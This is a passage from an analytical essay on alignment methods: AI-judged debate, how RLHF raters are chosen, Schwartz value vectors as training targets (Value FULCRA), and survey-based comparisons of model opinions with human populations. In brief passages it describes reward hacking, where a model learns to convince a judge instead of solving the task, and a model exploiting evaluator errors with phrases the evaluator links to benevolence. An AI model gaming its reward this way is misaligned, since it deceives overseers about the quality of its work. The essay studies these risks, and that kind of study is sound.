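In Carro and colleagues' experiment, majority votes were right 43.1 per cent of the time before debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting, since individual judges who had read a debate were right 61.3 per cent of the time. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Weighting post-debate votes by the judges' confidence raised their accuracy to 65.3 per cent, and individual judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time. These confidence results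 bear on whether developers should give more weight to confident ratings, a question in UK AISI's agenda.

Developers would like AI models to judge the debates because people are slow and expensive, but the results are mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with humanlike personas were 78.5 per cent accurate, better than the people they imitated. In Carro and colleagues' tests without assigned beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but cut that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that the facts were probably already in the stronger models' training data, so debate could add little. Expanding panels from three AI judges to seven brought no reliable benefit, which is unsurprising if judges make the same mistakes, because the theorem assumes that they err independently.

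Debate may still be useful for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with an AI judge. They found that debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to convince the judge instead of solving the task. But mathematics has answers that researchers can check, and no person judged these debates.

### Choosing the raters

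Even with a better procedure, what a reward model learns can depend on whom developers choose to give feedback, because the usual model pools everyone's choices. Suppose that 70 per cent of nurses and 40 per cent of physicians prefer the advice to talk to the colleague first. In a pool of 80 nurses and 20 physicians, 64 per cent prefer it. If the pool instead has 20 nurses and 80 physicians with the same preferences, only 46 per cent prefer it, and the other reply wins.

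Developers have sometimes chosen raters who agree with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating raters as an extension of the designers, as a source of evidence and as an authority in their own right. It places InstructGPT closest to the extension model, partly because OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. Screening for agreement is a sensible way to hire people to apply a company's standard, but it also removes many of those whose ratings would have shown that the standard is controversial.

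Removing inconsistent raters can change the result, even though the rule seems neutral. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identified raters in two sets of human feedback whose answers were highly inconsistent. Removing them reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This can happen because the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction rather than at random. For example, if 54 of 100 raters call a reply harmful, removing 20 inconsistent raters, 15 of whom called it harmful, leaves 39 who call it harmful and 41 who don't.

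Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of research in which people gave opinions they did not hold, or made them up on the spot from cues in the question. This research is a good reason to test raters for consistency, but not to discard everyone who fails. Raters may answer inconsistently because they are careless or because the question is hard, and a filter could remove more people from one community than from another.

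To check for this, a researcher needs to know who the raters are. The PRISM study, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, linked participants' backgrounds to their ratings of model replies. Such data let a researcher compare groups, or reweight the ratings to match a country's population and see whether the preferred reply changes. Ordinary comparison data don't allow this, because they record which reply was chosen but not who chose it. Knowing the raters' backgrounds doesn't settle which mixture of raters is right, though. A hospital, for example, would still have to decide whether it wants its staff's views on reporting errors or its patients'.

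### One set of values for the whole species?

An objection from anthropology and sociology is that Irving and Askell treat human values as one decision procedure that the whole species shares. Both fields broadly reject the idea that human ethics has an essential core. If they are right, a model trained on everyone's judgements could learn an average that represents no actual culture and that nobody would accept as a compromise.

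The objection also applies to what a debater learns. Developers reward it for predicting which argument a judge will accept, but software can predict how courts will rule without having ethical views. A self-driving car could learn to crash in whichever way minimises its owner's legal liability. Its behaviour might match local morality where the law does, but only by coincidence. On this view, the programme is cognitive science, because it studies a person alone with a transcript, whereas people form moral judgements through dealing with others in a particular place and time.

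It is mostly unfair to charge the 2019 paper with universalism. Irving and Askell write that "no learned model of human values will be universally applicable", and they expect cultures to keep disagreeing even after ideal reflection. They concentrate on one person's values because that problem is already hard. They also recognise that the right answer can vary between communities, as it does for how much a player should return in an experimental game after another player entrusts them with money. A researcher could learn the local standard by asking earlier players how much someone should return, but not by asking how much most people do return. This is close to Bicchieri's distinction between normative and empirical expectations.

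*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, lists "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision. A related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), describes values as varying greatly across individuals and cultures and changing over time.

The objection is much stronger against the experiments. Every debate experiment described here used questions with a correct answer, and UK AISI explicitly assumes in its agenda that the quality of outputs is knowable in theory. Researchers can therefore score a debate about whether a tenfold dose is dangerous, but they have no known correct answer for whether the pharmacist should put her patients' safety before her colleague's career. Irving and Askell suggest using questions where part of the answer is known. They cite a study in which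 researchers sent out around 5,000 CVs with either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. Researchers can't say which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name should not have mattered. Similarly, an experimenter could change the colleague's name and see whether judges still give the pharmacist the same advice. This would detect a bias, but it wouldn't show how to rank safety and loyalty.

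Facts and values are hard to separate, as Irving and Askell point out, so better factual judgement could still improve feedback on moral questions. Two raters who disagree about reporting the error may really disagree about whether the hospital punishes people who report, and a debate could help them find out. When raters disagree about values, Irving and Askell would have the system choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. They believe inaction is usually a safe fallback. It may not be in the pharmacist's case, because the error stays unreported while the system waits, and that is the outcome one side wanted.

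## Can a psychological theory of values serve as a training target?

Debate does not settle how much weight safety should have against loyalty. Some researchers would decide this before training by taking a list of values that psychologists have already tested on people, choosing how much a model's replies should support each one, and training the model to match. They usually use Schwartz's list.

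### Ten values in a circle

Nine of Schwartz's ten values fit neatly into four broader groups. The table gives examples of the narrower values that researchers use to measure each of the ten.

| Higher group | Values | Example items |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Choosing one's own goals, an exciting life |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Ambition, authority |
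| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Family security, obedience, respect for tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Honesty, equality |

Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, is the tenth value and lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. The order around the circle is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition, benevolence, and universalism. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. According to Schwartz, people everywhere experience conflict between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Conflicts between particular values, such as power and universalism or tradition and hedonism, are nearly as widespread.

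The evidence for the circle comes largely from questionnaires. In one, participants read 40 short descriptions of fictional people and rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. Researchers then correlate the scores for each pair of values and draw a map on which two values lie closer together the more positively their scores correlate. If the theory is right, the values should form a rough circle in the predicted order.

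*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports support for the theory from 82 countries. Individuals differ a great deal in their priorities, but the average priorities of most societies follow a similar order, which Schwartz calls surprising. The theory arranges ten values in a circle, and the circle is more firmly established than the number ten. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. Data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the distinctions between all 19 and largely supported their predicted order. A developer who uses ten values has therefore chosen a level of detail, and a finer division would show some conflicts that ten values hide.

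### Turning a reply into ten numbers

In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) present their work as the first to approach language model alignment through an established theory of values. Developers often aim for replies that are helpful, honest and harmless, or list particular risks to avoid, such as insults and breaches of privacy. Yao and colleagues object that these targets are imprecise, that a list of known risks does not cover new ones, and that nobody can see which considerations led a model to its reply. They argue that basic values would be clearer targets because psychologists have defined them and the relations between them. In their view, basic values would also be more adaptable, because a different culture would need only a different mix of the same ten values, and more transparent, because developers could see which values a reply served.

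They built their dataset in five steps:

1. They took 2,500 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, with two replies to each from various open models. This gave 5,000 replies.
2. GPT-4 compared each reply with a list of 58 specific items, such as "have privacy" and "be honest". A reply could support an item (+1), oppose it (−1) or have no clear connection with it (0). The prompts printed in the paper list only 54 items, because some did not clearly belong to one value.
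3. GPT-4 did this five times with different prompts. One asked for all the relevant items at once, one split the list in two, one went through the items singly, one told GPT-4 to act as an expert on Schwartz's theory, and one changed the order. The majority label won.
4. Three annotators with master's degrees in psychology corrected the replies on which the five sets of labels were inconsistent.
5. The item labels became a vector of ten numbers, one for each of Schwartz's values.

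One question was how much hitmen cost. The first reply warned that hiring one is illegal and offered help to anyone in danger. It received +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. The second reply quoted a price range and some optional extras, and received +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security. The best argument for the method is that these labels, unlike a single reward score, show the reasons behind a rating, so people can dispute a label they disagree with.

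Yao and colleagues then trained smaller models to produce the vector automatically. The developer chooses a target vector, and training rewards the language model for replies whose vectors are close to it.

### What the distance rewards

Yao and colleagues do not specify how to measure distance. The natural choice is the straight-line distance, which for a reply with values v and a target t is

distance = √((v1 − t1)² + (v2 − t2)² + … + (v10 − t10)²)

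Suppose a hospital cares about only two values, security and benevolence, and sets the target at (1, 1). The pharmacist asks the hospital's chatbot what to do about her colleague's dosing error, and annotators label five possible replies.

| Reply | Security, benevolence | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Report it today, and tell her that you have." | (1, 1) | 0 |
| "Don't report it. Forgive her, and check her prescriptions yourself from now on." | (1, 1) | 0 |
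| "Every workplace is different." | (0, 0) | 1.41 |
| "Report it, and tell her that somebody else did." | (1, −1) | 2 |
| "Forget it, and blame the nurse if anyone asks." | (−1, −1) | 2.83 |

If the reward is the negative of the distance, training will correctly steer the model away from blaming the nurse. But the first two replies will get the same reward, although one tells the pharmacist to report the error and the other tells her not to. Both protect patients to some extent, and both are benevolent. In Yao and colleagues' list, benevolence includes honesty and responsibility, which favour a report, but also forgiveness and loyalty to friends, which favour keeping quiet. The pharmacist's dilemma is partly a conflict within a single value, which a vector with one number for benevolence cannot represent. Keeping all 58 items would help in this case, but two replies could still support the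 same items and give opposite advice.

The reply that every workplace is different shows another problem. It supports neither value, yet it is closer to the target than a reply that serves security at the expense of benevolence. When two values really conflict, a model trained on this distance would score better by saying nothing of substance than by taking a side. A developer could add up the gaps without squaring them, which would put both replies at a distance of 2, or could give security more weight. How the model handles conflicts would then depend on the formula, which Schwartz's theory doesn't specify.

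Having only three labels also makes it hard to represent priorities, which are central to the theory. Suppose the hospital wants full support for security but only moderate support for benevolence, and sets the target at (1, 0.5). Replies at (1, 1) and (1, 0) are both 0.5 away from it, so training would not favor either. GPT-4's instructions distinguished between a value that was relevant, one that was important and one "of supreme importance", but the final vectors record all three as +1.

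### How good are the labels?

Because GPT-4 supplied most of the labels, Yao and colleagues asked it and three people to label 200 replies from scratch. GPT-4's answers to different prompts agreed with one another about as well as the people did, at around 0.65 for the specific items and 0.72 for the ten values. When the same people revised GPT-4's labels, they agreed with one another much more. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels are valid. It may be, but annotators who start from the same suggestions tend to agree whether or not the suggestions are good. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment often deferred to a model in a similar way.

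Voting across five prompts gives little protection against mistakes that all five share. If GPT-4 misinterprets conformity, it will probably do so under every prompt, and the annotators will never see those replies because the labels agree. The paper is also unclear about which replies the annotators saw. Its formula gives 0 for perfect agreement and higher scores as the labels diverge, but the text says that replies scoring below 0.6 went to annotators, so either the formula or the threshold is presumably reversed.

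Other models might have given different answers from GPT-4. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to rate how strongly texts supported or opposed each of Schwartz's values, on a scale from −10 to 10. For 48 per cent of the texts, one model rated the text as supporting a value while another rated it as opposing the same value. Using five prompts with a single model can't detect this kind of disagreement.

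The automatic evaluator adds errors of its own. The best version, based on the language model Llama 2, predicted 83.2 per cent of the labels correctly. Its accuracy was highest for values that seldom came up, such as stimulation (94.4 per cent), where "no connection" is usually a safe guess. It was 71.6 per cent for security and only 63.0 per cent for benevolence, which are among the values that Yao and colleagues found most often in the data. The distance depends on all ten numbers. If mistakes on different values were independent, the evaluator would get all ten right for only about 14 per cent of replies. The true figure is probably higher, since some replies are easier than others on every value, but a model in training would still receive many wrong rewards and could learn to exploit them, for example by using phrases that the evaluator associates with benevolence. The Deep Value Benchmark,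 a separate test, examines whether models learn values or surface features such as these phrases.

The evaluator did pass a rough check. On 500 new adversarial questions, the evaluator, an ordinary reward model and ChatGPT's safety ratings all rated the replies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 best among five models and those of Vicuna-13B worst. Safe replies in the dataset mostly supported security, conformity, benevolence and universalism. This makes the vectors useful for explaining why a reply is unsafe, but all the questions in the dataset were meant to provoke harm. Conformity means obeying the law when someone asks about hitmen, but it could mean obeying the manager when the pharmacist is told to keep quiet about the error. A developer who sets conformity at +1 because safe replies in this dataset tend to support it might get a model that is too ready to recommend obedience elsewhere.

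The 2023 version of the paper proposes training on the distance but reports no results from doing so. The published version, *Value FULCRA* (2024), expands the dataset to 20,000 replies and reports that its training method, BaseAlign, achieves better alignment with less data. This evidence is weaker if the evaluator that judged the replies learned from the same labels, because it would miss the same mistakes.

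### Asking for a value instead of training it

Most later work varies the prompt without changing the model. This is a weaker test of a training target, but it shows whether models can express Schwartz's values consistently.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, told seven models to imagine being a person who cares greatly about one of the ten values. The prompt for power, for example, adds that this person values social status, prestige and control over people and resources. The models then answered over five million questions from psychological questionnaires. Yehudai and colleagues combined the answers into simulated populations and drew the same kind of map that psychologists draw for people. They rotated and resized this map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch. A score of 100 means a perfect match.

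A mixture with equal numbers of the ten characters scored 79.4 on average across the models. The best mixture, which scored 82.8, used the proportions of people who have each value as their dominant one. The model without a value prompt represented everyone else, up to 53 per cent of people according to the cited study. All seven models produced a recognisable circle.

The circle is less surprising than it looks, because the prompts use descriptions from Schwartz's own research and the questionnaire covers much the same things in other words. A model prompted to value prestige and control can easily infer how to answer a question about being in charge. The other questionnaires, on giving to charity, helping others, personality and everyday behaviour, are more informative because the prompts do not mention those subjects directly. For each one, Yehudai and colleagues compared the links between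 values and behaviour in the models with those in people. The average correlation was 0.78 for a charity game and 0.73 for everyday behaviour, but only 0.45 for choosing which causes to support and 0.39 for helping and sharing. One small model scored slightly below zero on that last test.

These results partly answer the objection that Schwartz's theory describes people and should not be applied to machines. A model can play a person whose values relate to one another roughly as a real person's do. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the model's internal states, and a developer need not make one either. But playing a character is different from being an assistant, and nothing in these experiments suggests that an assistant's ordinary replies follow Schwartz's circle. The evidence from 82 countries is about how people describe themselves, so it does not extend to the labels that GPT-4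 puts on replies about hitmen.

The +1 label for achievement shows how a value's meaning can change when it is applied to a model. In Schwartz's theory, someone who values achievement wants to be successful and capable. Yao and colleagues found achievement throughout their data, and they attribute this to the models' tendency to complete tasks successfully. The reply that quoted prices for a hitman got the label because it answered the question. This can reasonably be called helpfulness, but nobody has shown that it relates to other values the way a person's ambition does.

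### Can a developer set the strength of a value?

A training target needs to measure how strongly a text expresses a value, as well as whether it does. Kim and colleagues tried to build such a measure by replacing ratings with comparisons. Their models read two texts and chose the one that supported a given value more. From these choices they fitted a score for each text with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to longer rankings. The method is therefore close to the one behind ordinary reward models, except that every comparison is about a named value. The sign of the score flipped between models for 29 per cent of texts, compared with 48 per cent under direct rating, and the order of two texts matched existing human labels 84.2 per cent of the time, up from 77.4.

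Kim and colleagues fit the scores separately for each value and warn that the scales are not comparable. A text can score 6 for security and 4 for benevolence without supporting security more strongly. This is an important limitation for a target vector because Schwartz's theory is about which values take priority over others, and the scores do not measure that.

With this measure, Kim and colleagues tested how far prompts could move ten models on 32 values from four theories, including Schwartz's. The prompts asked the models to support or reject a value, either strongly or slightly. Some models, such as Grok-4 and Gemma-3, moved a long way in both directions. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 moved little, and barely at all when told to reject benevolence or universalism. Whether this resistance is a fault depends on the purpose, because a model that can be prompted to reject benevolence is easier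 to adapt to different users but also easier to misuse.

The values also differed in how easily they could be raised or lowered. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, hedonism was easier to raise than to lower, and security was already so high in many replies that it could mostly only fall. When Kim and colleagues asked for two similar values together, each responded more or less independently. A prompt can also ask for two opposed values, but the models then tended to favour one, as Schwartz's circle would suggest. With five values at once, the one with the strongest positive target largely determined the result, and negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. A developer therefore can't adjust the ten values in a target independently.

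Kim and colleagues also checked whether value profiles help a model predict how groups of Americans answer opinion surveys. They built a profile for each of 22 groups from 5 per cent of the survey data. With the profile in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 56.6 to 59.1 per cent for one model, from 51.2 to 55.7 for another and from 56.8 to 59.1 for a third. The gains are modest, and the comparison favours the profile because it contains information from the groups' actual answers, whereas the ordinary prompt only names the group. Comparing the profile with a prompt that included some of those answers would have been a fairer test of whether the values add anything.

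The results of any such experiment depend on how accurately it measures values. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, asked a model to continue 1,000 dialogues in line with each of Schwartz's values. Their success score rose from 0.57 with a neutral prompt to 0.83. The largest improvement was in self-direction, but their value detector classified self-direction correctly only 52 per cent of the time when they tested it on labelled text with three possible labels. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the score rose for all ten values, but its size is uncertain.

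### Does changing one value shift the others?

If values form a system, training a model to care more about one could change its other values unnoticed. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, designed an experiment to detect this. They generated two everyday scenes for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and religion, for 264 in total. For each scene and each of 56 specific values, a model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that suppressed it, which produced 29,568 items. In one scene, a stay-at-home father is making breakfast. He expresses hedonism by pouring plenty of syrup on the pancakes, and suppresses it by going without the coffee he wants and looking after the children.

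Four models judged such actions on a five-point scale before and after an attempt to strengthen or suppress one value. Chen and Shen converted the answers to scores between −1 and 1, averaged them into Schwartz's ten values, and recorded how much each value changed. Then they calculated how closely the changes in each pair of values went together across the scenes. Their summary figure for the whole system is

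nVAT = √(sum of all squared correlations) / √10

This formula can't produce the figures in the paper, which run from about 0.09 to 0.16. The diagonal of the ten-by-ten correlation table holds each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1. Those ten entries alone make the sum at least 10, so nVAT can never be less than 1. Chen and Shen leave the diagonal out of their charts and perhaps also left it out of the calculation, but they don't mention doing so. If they left it out, a figure of 0.12 would mean a typical correlation of only 0.04 between the changes in two values.

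Chen and Shen also describe the figure as an average strength of correlation, which would make it 0.12, still a weak correlation. The test set had about 80 scenes. If each scene supplies one data point, two unrelated lists of that length would typically correlate with a strength of about 0.11 by chance. Chen and Shen check that their figure is stable when they drop some scenes or use a different measure of correlation, but they don't compare it with what unrelated changes would produce.

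The "tax" also hardly changes with how much the target value moves. With eight examples in the prompt, Gemini scored 0.83 for suppressing hedonism, with a tax of 0.13, while GPT-4o-mini, with four examples, scored 0.02 on the same task, with a tax of 0.14. Such numbers are a poor basis for concluding that aligning a model with one value measurably harms the others.

The changes in the target values are more useful, because Chen and Shen trained one of the models, the small open model Qwen3-4B, as well as prompting it. They trained it either on examples of the desired behaviour (supervised fine-tuning) or directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average changes over several stages of training. By the paper's definition, suppressing a value should produce a negative number, but positive numbers count as success in all its tables, so Chen and Shen presumably reversed the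 sign for suppression.

| Aim | Prompting | Training on examples | Training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen security | 0.12 to 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Suppress power | 0.07 to 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Suppress hedonism | 0.39 to 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Suppress stimulation | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Prompting worked better than training in nearly every case, and both kinds of training reduced the model's support for security when they were meant to increase it. The averages include early stages of training, and the figure for training on examples to suppress hedonism comes from a single stage. Chen and Shen targeted one value at a time, so they did not test Yao and colleagues' distance. Still, their results suggest that training on data about a named value does not necessarily produce more of that value.

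Chen and Shen's individual examples are better evidence of side effects than the summary figure. In a scene at a crowded health fair, the model at first helped families find the right services and offered to watch their children. When prompted to suppress power, it avoided "stepping in or directing others" and left the families to manage on their own. Directing people is a use of power, but it was also how the model helped, so a developer trying to prevent power-seeking could make a model less helpful. Chen and Shen picked examples with large changes, so they show that suppressing one value can damage another, but not how often this happens.

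### Who chooses the target?

Schwartz's theory describes how people rank their values but was never meant to determine which ranking is best, so even a perfect evaluator would need a target from another source. Yao and colleagues suggest that the target could come from a group of people such as sociologists, from the average values of a country or culture, or from each user's answers to a value questionnaire.

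A panel of sociologists would at least make the decision visible. But the result's authority would come from the panel, and people who disagreed with it could reasonably ask why sociologists should decide, using the theory's terms to make their argument.

National averages look more democratic, and surveys such as the European Social Survey already collect the data. But if most societies rank values in a similar order, as Schwartz found, many national targets will be close together, and averaging will hide the large differences between individuals. If half of a country's people wanted the model to support tradition strongly and half wanted it to oppose tradition just as strongly, the average would be 0, the same as in a country where nobody cared. The surveys also ask people what matters in their own lives, and someone who values obedience in her children may not want a chatbot to recommend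 it to everyone.

Individual targets avoid averaging people's values but widen this gap. Suppose a user's questionnaire shows that she values power highly. Her assistant could help her gain influence over other people, or it could try to gain influence itself, and both might count as support for power. She would probably welcome the first and object to the second. Other people might object to both, but their values do not appear in her vector.

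A psychological theory of values still has the advantage of transparency. If the hospital published its target for security and benevolence, the pharmacists could read it and argue about it, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. They would also notice that they couldn't work out from it whether to report the error. A developer can get much of the benefit of transparency by using value labels to inspect replies after training, when a wrong label leads to an argument between colleagues but doesn't affect what the model learns.

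## Can surveys and questionnaires show whose values a model expresses?

A developer who wants a model to match a country's average values needs to know how close it already is. The obvious way to find out is to give the model and the country's people the same survey questions and compare their answers. Researchers who did this often concluded that chatbots express the values of rich Western countries, or of educated liberals within them. The reliability of these conclusions depends on how the researchers compared the answers, and on whether listing the options in a different order would have changed the model's answers.

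### Two ways to survey a society

The World Values Survey has gathered answers from people in over 100 countries over the past 40 years. Its latest round, from 2017 to 2022, has usable answers from about 95,000 people. Some questions are about politics and the economy, such as whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Others are about family, religion and personal life.

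The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to place countries on an axis from traditional to secular values. Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, list five of the views at the traditional end, with the weight each one carries:

- God is very important in the respondent's life (0.70).
- Children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination (0.61).
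- Abortion is never justifiable (0.61).
- The respondent has a strong sense of national pride (0.60).
- There should be more respect for authority (0.51).

The weights come from correlations between people's answers. Someone who says God is very important in her life is also more likely to reject abortion, so each answer is evidence about the other. A model's answers might not follow this pattern, and if they don't, its position on the axis is an average of unrelated answers.

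The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures on six dimensions: power distance, individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Power distance is the extent to which people accept that power is unequal. A pharmacist in a country with high power distance might find it harder to report her department head's error. Researchers calculate the scores from a questionnaire with 24 items, each on a five-point scale. The dimensions describe countries rather than individuals, so it isn't clear what a score means for a single respondent, whether a person or a model.

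### How a model fills in a survey

The usual method comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked the American public. They chose opinion polls because experts pick the topics and word the questions carefully, and because thousands of people have already answered them.

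Suppose a hospital survey asks staff whether people should report every error, most errors, or only those that harm a patient. A researcher gives the model the same question with the options labelled A, B and C, and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The model gives "A" a probability of 0.06 as the next piece of text, "B" 0.12 and "C" 0.42. The remaining 0.40 is spread over other continuations, such as the start of a sentence explaining that it has no opinion. The researcher ignores these and rescales the other three probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 10 per cent for A, 20 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C.

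The rescaling lets researchers compare the model with people, but it also hides how often the model would have avoided the question. Santurkar and colleagues handled refusals separately where a survey offered refusal as an option. The models rarely chose it, some only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, although developers had encouraged the models trained on human feedback not to take sides on contentious issues.

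### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Suppose that 50 per cent of the staff choose "every error", 30 per cent "most" and 20 per cent "only harmful ones". Santurkar and colleagues would compare this with the model's 10, 20 and 70 per cent by using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. Effort here means the share of answers moved, multiplied by the number of steps they move. To turn the model's answers into the staff's, the researcher moves 50 per cent from the third option to the second, then 40 per cent from the second to the first:

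distance = 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9

The largest possible distance with three options is 2, when everyone is at one end and the model is at the other. Dividing the distance of 0.9 by 2 gives 0.45. Santurkar and colleagues subtract this from 1 to get a similarity score, which here is 0.55.

If the options are numbered 1 to 3, the staff's mean answer is 1.7 and the model's is 2.6. The difference is again 0.9, so comparing the means would have been enough here. But suppose half the staff want every error reported, half want only harmful ones reported, and the model always chooses "most". Both means are 2, yet every staff answer is one step away from the model's, so the distance is 1, or 0.5 after division. A hospital that compared only the means would think the model represented its staff perfectly, even though the model never gives an answer that any of them gave.

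The score itself has some odd consequences. The table compares three models with the original staff, who split 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

| Model | Every error | Most | Only harmful ones | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.55 |
| Always gives the staff's most common answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Picks at random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.85 |

The model that picks at random gets the best score because its answers are spread out like the staff's. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the group.

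### What the models answered for themselves

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. They compared the models' answers with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats and people over 65. Every group was closer to the public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

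Models trained only to predict text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. This roughly fits what OpenAI had reported about its labellers. Few of them were over 65, and all nine models matched that age group poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn that they can't infer who the labellers were from the models' answers, since the labellers for OpenAI's commercial products are not publicly known.

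The political differences were also small. The most recent of the nine models, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for people who called themselves very conservative. On a question with four options, that gap is less than a fifth of the distance between adjacent options. The same model's answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives, so it was liberal only on average across topics.

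A more serious problem is that text-davinci-003 usually gave over 99 per cent of the probability to one option. For instance, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, which left out every Democrat who disagreed with the majority. If Santurkar and colleagues had compared it only with each group's most common answer, they would have missed this and concluded that it represented Democrats very well. The problem doesn't seem limited to one old model. Sorensen (2025) found in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that the usual ways of training models to follow instructions made their answers match human distributions less well.

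Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, of which 353 come from the World Values Survey and the rest from Pew's international polls. They tested one model from Anthropic, where they worked. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were also far more concentrated on a single option than those of any of these populations. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model assigned a probability of 1.35 per cent to the economy, which was the choice of 41.2 per cent of Americans, 48.7 per cent of Turks and 83.1 per cent of Russians.

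Durmus and colleagues measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions option by option and ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" are equally far from that country. This is a drawback for questions about how much or how often, but it is reasonable for questions whose options have no order, such as whether something is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

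Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback made little difference to whose opinions the model resembled, which surprised them. They also write that the surveys, which were not designed for language models, have limited construct validity when researchers use them this way.

Even with a valid questionnaire, researchers must decide which groups to compare a model with. Two nurses of the same age, income and party can disagree completely about reporting errors. Sorensen inferred short descriptions of people's values from judgements they had made, then grouped the people by these descriptions. These groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. A model that seems to match no age group or party might therefore match a group of people who share values but differ in age and party.

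### Answering for someone else

A researcher can also ask a model how someone from Russia would answer. This prediction can be checked against the distribution of Russians' answers that the survey measured. When the model answers for itself, there is no fact about its opinion to check against, so its answer can be compared only with its other answers. People can also answer both kinds of question, and may be good at one and bad at the other, like the landlords in the 1972 study who misjudged one another.

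Naming a country in the prompt moved the Anthropic model's answers towards that country's, but Durmus and colleagues doubt that this reflects much understanding. One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans answered that it is unacceptable. With no country named, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent. When prompted to answer as a Russian, it gave 73.9 per cent and explained that Russians hold traditional family values. It gave "acceptable" only 0.5 per cent, although 42.1 per cent of Russians chose that answer.

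Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have the same effect. The model's answers to Russian questions were still closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports somewhat better results. Models usually came closer to a country's scores on Hofstede's dimensions when prompted in its language. But the study also found that the models gave every country nearly the same scores, close to the middle of almost every dimension. The researchers had to correct their measure for this, because a country whose true scores are near the middle would look well represented even if the model didn't distinguish it from its neighbours.

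Santurkar and colleagues tested models on 500 contentious questions, using prompts that described 22 American groups. They described each group in three ways and, for each question, kept whichever prompt brought the model closest to the group. This method favors the models, because a user doesn't know in advance which prompt will work best. Even so, the match improved only modestly, and models that had matched some groups better than others mostly continued to do so.

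Benkler and colleagues used open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. They prompted text-davinci-003 to play people of various ages, sexes and nationalities in an interview and asked what beliefs were fundamental to their lives. They used another language model to classify whether each reply agreed with items from the World Values Survey, which let them place the replies on the traditional-secular axis. The replies varied much less than real people's answers and were generally too traditional. They also became more traditional with the age of the person being played, whereas older people in the survey were slightly less traditional.

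The results for individual countries show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. For Nigeria, the model's error was the second smallest of the eight countries. Its answers were roughly right for the average Nigerian, but they explained only 1 per cent of the differences between Nigerians of different ages and sexes. For the Czech Republic, the answers explained 57 per cent of those differences, but the error was nearly six times as large because they were wrong for Czechs of every age and sex.

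### Do the answers survive a change of format?

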